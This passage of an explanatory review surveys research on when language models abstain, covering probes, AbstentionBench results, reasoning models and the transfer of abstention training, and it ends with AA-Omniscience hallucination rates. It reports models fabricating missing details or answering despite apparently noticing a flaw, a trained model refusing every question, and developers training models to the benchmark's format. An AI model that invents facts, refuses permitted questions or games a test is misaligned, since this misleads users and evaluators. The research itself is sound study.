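A probe can read the signal at more points when a model writes out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues, who tested models on the edited mathematics problems in SUM, proposed checking a probe after each stretch of reasoning and stopping the model when the question looks unanswerable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares this method with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 4B, using 1,000 held-out questions. The probe reached an abstention accuracy of 79.2% and the reward-trained model reached 83.4%. The original model reached 79.4% when prompted to stop if information was missing, so here too the probe did no better than a good instruction.

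Probes look more useful for predicting mistakes. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from activations during reasoning, whether the model will eventually reach the right answer. A network trained on school mathematics and tested on olympiad problems did almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. In both directions, the transferred network beat every baseline at every abstention rate. Both sets of problems were mathematics, however, so these results don't establish that the method transfers to other subjects.

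Confident mistakes are harder to prevent. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on PopQA questions. Where a model had given no right answer in six attempts, steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points if its main answer came up in at most two of the five other attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points if it came up in four or five. Steering also rarely recovered a right answer, even when the model had produced it in another attempt. An assistant that invents a different director of the Riverside branch each time might therefore learn to decline, while one that always gives the same wrong name would mostly keep giving it.

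There is less evidence on using the signal in training. GeoDe, which used a probe to choose fine-tuning examples, brought only a small gain over R-Tuning on Qwen3 8B, and nearly half of that gain could be achieved without a probe.

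## Do models abstain on questions unlike those they were trained on?

A patron sees only a model's reply, whatever its activations contain. Patrons will ask questions that the library's supplier didn't think of when it made the training examples. An assistant that has learned to decline when a page doesn't state the fine may still answer a question that rests on a false premise or leaves out a detail. Checking for this requires a test that covers many reasons for abstaining.

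### Twenty datasets and six reasons to abstain

AbstentionBench is the broadest such test. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed a shortlist of 82 datasets, kept 17 and made three more. The benchmark mixes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones and covers six reasons to abstain.

| Reason | One of the datasets | What makes its questions unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Known Unknowns | They ask about the future or unsolved problems |
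| False premise | FalseQA | They assume something untrue |
| Outdated knowledge | FreshQA | The answer changed after the models' training |
| Personal opinion | MoralChoice | They pose dilemmas with no agreed answer |
| Missing context | MediQ | The patient's details are gone |
| Unclear intent | SituatedQA | They don't say which country they mean |

Four of the 20 datasets contain mathematics or science. These include the three new datasets, which the researchers made by taking existing problems and deleting the background that comes before the final question. For example, the earlier problem about Ana's late museum pass would become "How much does she owe?"

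A reply counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses real uncertainty, asks for a missing detail or corrects a false premise. This is fairer than searching for the words "I don't know", but it requires judging each reply. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge, and its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. With that much error in the judging, a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one abstains better than the other.

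The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Needless abstentions were rare on most of the datasets. The table shows averages for some of the 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Accuracy when it should answer | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
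| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 81% | 46% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Size made almost no difference. The largest Llama has 50 times as many weights as the smallest and abstained only slightly more often.

The kind of question mattered far more. Recall was nearly perfect on Known Unknowns and close to zero on MediQ. Overall, models handled only questions that nobody can answer well, perhaps because their subject makes them easy to recognize. MediQ is also multiple-choice, so a model can always pick an answer from the list. On FreshQA, the models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less, while on the school mathematics problems they tended to abstain more.

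### How training for reasoning affected abstention

The two lowest scores in the table belong to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers made both by further training an ordinary model, so Kirichenko and colleagues could compare each with the model it was built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had a recall of 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, and recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects the reasoning training was meant to improve.

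In one failure, s1.1 invented the missing part of the problem. As its reasoning limit rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one mathematics set and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no such trend. On graduate-level science questions, its abstention recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

Kirichenko and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their suspicion that rewarding correct answers pushes models toward definite replies. They also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewards correct answers lowered average recall by only 1 point in the larger model and 2 points in the smaller one. The two models with big losses had been fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model and had not gone through that kind of reinforcement learning.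 If nearly all of those worked examples ended in an answer, the models may have learned to end their own reasoning with one.

The damage doesn't seem inherent in reasoning models. Liu and colleagues tested several on UMWP, one of the 20 datasets, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from the same family as the DeepSeek model above, abstained on 48% of the unanswerable problems. Qwen3 8B, a newer reasoning model of about the same size, abstained on 80%.

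A prompt can also recover some of the loss. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with no significant rise in needless abstentions. They doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, but it suggests that the models could have abstained on some of the questions they got wrong.

### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

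The reasoning often contains doubts that the final answer leaves out. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning too, it found more abstentions but also produced more false positives. These were especially common with s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work, which suggests that doubts in the reasoning can be a learned writing style.

Liu and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 problems from SUM, the set of edited competition mathematics. When a model failed to abstain, it either made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem, or looped until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. Given a problem with the undefined symbol ⊗, one model kept returning to the same sentence and guessing again at what the symbol meant.

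To test whether the models had detected the flaw, the researchers interrupted these failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had kept repeating the same reasoning, the model could correctly say "I don't know". The share was lower among attempts that had ended in a made-up answer, though it rose with model size. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and they did so correctly in a high percentage of the failed attempts.

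Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models answer "knowingly" goes a little too far. Asking a model to explain why a problem can't be solved tells it that the problem can't be solved, so it may find the flaw only after that hint. Making the same request about solvable problems would show how often a model invents a flaw when asked for one. The request for an immediate answer is better evidence because it doesn't presuppose a flaw, but each attempt offered several chances to say "I don't know". The phrase also came up less often in failed attempts than in successful ones. So in many cases the model probably had some indication of the flaw, but a weaker one than when it abstained.

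Stopping the reasoning early helps, which fits this account. One existing method, which stops once the model's interim answers agree, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate on the unanswerable problems from 21% to 56%, but lowered its accuracy on solvable ones from 70% to 63%. For Qwen3 14B, abstention rose less, from 54% to 66%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by 3 points.

When the models abstained, they usually gave the right reason. Qwen3 14B correctly explained the flaw in about nine in ten of the SUM problems on which it abstained. A model that abstained because edited problems look odd would explain the flaw correctly less often.

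### From questions about dates to other questions

Scores on AbstentionBench don't show whether abstention transfers from one kind of question to another, because most developers don't publish what they trained their models on. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) controlled the training themselves. They used TimeQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on a date, each paired with a long passage. When asked who the actress Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, her husband from 1968 to 1974, instead of giving the correct response, "No Answer".

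The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on TimeQA's questions and answers, including "No Answer" where it applied. They also trained the smaller model with rewards. It first learned from worked solutions written by o1, and then went through GRPO. A correct abstention earned 1 point, a correct answer earned up to 2, and a wrong answer or a needless abstention earned nothing. (Every reply in the required format earned another half point.)

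The small model trained with rewards gave more exactly correct responses than GPT-4o, with 43.4% versus 40.0% on the easier half of TimeQA and 35.8% versus 30.0% on the harder half. But it abstained poorly even on TimeQA. On the easier half, it declined 123 of 322 unanswerable questions and also declined 228 answerable ones.

Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, so the researchers tried again with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model then declined all 2,866 test questions. Arora and colleagues produced the same constant refusal in their maze.

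Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on three datasets unrelated to dates. SQuAD 2.0 already contains unanswerable questions. For MMLU and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice, they removed the right option from 12% of the questions and a wrong option from the rest, leaving three options each. The table covers models trained on the easier half of TimeQA. Each cell shows the percentage of unanswerable questions the model declined, then the percentage of answerable ones it declined, both calculated from the paper's counts.

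| Model | Training on TimeQA | SQuAD 2.0 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 83% / 71% | 8% / 6% | 15% / 15% |
| 1.5B | Fine-tuning | 69% / 45% | 12% / 8% | 18% / 9% |
| 1.5B | Rewards | 1% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| 7B | None | 13% / 1% | 7% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | 69% / 22% | 17% / 5% | 14% / 8% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention does not transfer easily to new kinds of question, and most of the results in the table support this. On the multiple-choice sets, every model declined fewer than a fifth of the unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning on the harder half of TimeQA helped less, and training with rewards almost eliminated abstention. For example, one passage in SQuAD 2.0 mentions that pharmacies in the Netherlands often use a symbol called the Bowl of Hygieia. When asked which country no longer uses it, the reward-trained model answered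 "Netherlands" instead of abstaining.

The 7B model's result on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't fit that conclusion. Before fine-tuning, it declined unanswerable questions 11 percentage points more often than answerable ones, and afterwards 47 points more often. That is substantial transfer, although the model also began to decline more than a fifth of answerable questions.

### Why the results on transfer disagree

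Other researchers report more success. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" after testing R-Tuning on a new dataset. Arora and colleagues trained GracefulRL only on mathematics, and it did fairly well on a sample of AbstentionBench. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

Some of it comes from which questions the researchers score. In the SQuAD column, fine-tuning the 1.5B model widened the gap between how often it declined unanswerable and answerable questions from 11 to 23 points. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would not show this improvement. It would rank the untrained model first, because that model declined the most unanswerable questions, even though it also declined 71% of the answerable ones. The near-perfect abstention rates of R-Tuning and GeoDe are open to the same objection.

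A low abstention rate can also be mistaken for good transfer. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL model declined very few school mathematics problems, but all the problems had answers. The reward-trained model in the table hardly ever declines anything, so it would probably decline few of them too. The success of rewards in that experiment is therefore compatible with their failure on TimeQA.

How closely the new questions resemble the training questions also seems to matter. In TimeQA and SQuAD 2.0, a question is unanswerable because the passage doesn't answer it. To notice that the right option is missing from a multiple-choice list, the model has to know the right answer or at least reject every option listed. The 7B model's gap grew by 36 points on SQuAD 2.0, but only by about 8 on MMLU and 6 on HellaSwag, which are both multiple-choice.

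Tülu 3 also offers some support. Its early stages of training improved abstention for most of the six reasons in AbstentionBench but made it worse when context was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data had few examples of that kind. The data did include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply fulfil, and AbstentionBench includes other examples from the same collection, so some of the improvement may not be transfer.

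The base model also made a difference. With the same fine-tuning, the gap on SQuAD 2.0 grew three times as much for the 7B model as for the 1.5B one. The larger model may be better at telling whether a passage answers a question, which would leave it less to learn. But the models also differed before fine-tuning, when one declined most questions and the other almost none. Two models from one family are also too few to establish a pattern.

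The effect of the training method is harder to isolate. Fine-tuning clearly did better than rewards on the 1.5B model, but this reward favored answering. A model that can't tell which TimeQA questions are unanswerable would average 0.12 points by declining every question, but at least 0.8 by answering every question and getting 40% right. Declining a question scores higher on average only if the chance that it is unanswerable is more than about twice the model's chance of answering it correctly. GracefulRL, by contrast, gives credit for abstaining on any problem the model would otherwise get wrong, so it doesn't depend on a small share of labeled examples. The failure on TimeQA is therefore much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general than against this reward and mix of questions.

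On balance, the choice of test questions and the kind of gap explain more of the disagreement than any general ability or inability to transfer abstention. A supplier that trains the library's assistant on incomplete pages can expect some improvement on other incomplete pages, but has much less reason to expect it on questions with false premises or about facts missing from the model's weights.

### How the leading models do

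The most regularly updated figures for current models come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions in six broad fields. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which it says drops questions that had become too easy or were already public and adds new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

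Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. It is easily confused with the selective risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule from earlier with *k* = 1.

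Here is how two imaginary models would do on 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15/25 = 60% | 15/90 = 17% | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 5/50 = 10% | 5/55 = 9% | 45 |

Model A answers far more questions correctly and has the better net score, but its hallucination rate is six times model B's. Neither model is better for every purpose. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, model A scores 30 and model B scores 35.

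The rate can rise even when the model gets no worse. Suppose model B learns the answers to 25 questions it used to decline and otherwise behaves as before. It now gets 75 right and 5 wrong and declines 20. It makes the same number of mistakes, but its hallucination rate has doubled to 5/25, or 20%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

The table shows the rates that Artificial Analysis reported in October and November 2026. High effort was the top setting for the Gemini models.

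| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

When the best models fail to produce a right answer, some guess more than half the time and others almost never do. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, although only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right. The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, and the Claude Opus 5.5 figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October.

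Two models that Artificial Analysis tested on the same questions resemble the imaginary pair. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini got fewer questions right but had a higher net score because it guessed much less often.

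Leading models have improved on this test. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On the old questions, GPT-6 Astra later had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but on the revised questions, so the increase from 51% doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse at declining.

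Other figures called "hallucination rates" can differ widely. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, hours later, 2%. A rate that counts errors among all of a model's replies will usually be much lower than one that excludes correct answers, and easier questions would lower it further. Without knowing the formula and the questions, a reader can infer little from such a number about when a model declines to answer.

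None of these scores shows how a model came to abstain. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could come from fine-tuning on its own failures, from a reward for abstaining, or from a confidence threshold that Google applies after training. The model might recognize the particular facts it lacks, or it might decline whole subjects in which it often fails. It might also decline many questions it could have answered, which the formula counts the same as questions about facts it never learned. One way to check is to make the model answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, and see how many of the declined ones it gets right.

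AA-Omniscience may already be familiar to the models it is used to test. The K2 Team used the test's own prompt to create abstention data for its K2-Horizon models, and other developers could do the same. Keeping the questions private prevents models from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train them to decline in this exact format. A model with a very low hallucination rate on the test could still invent a fine when a library patron asks about a late museum pass and the library's page doesn't list the fine.
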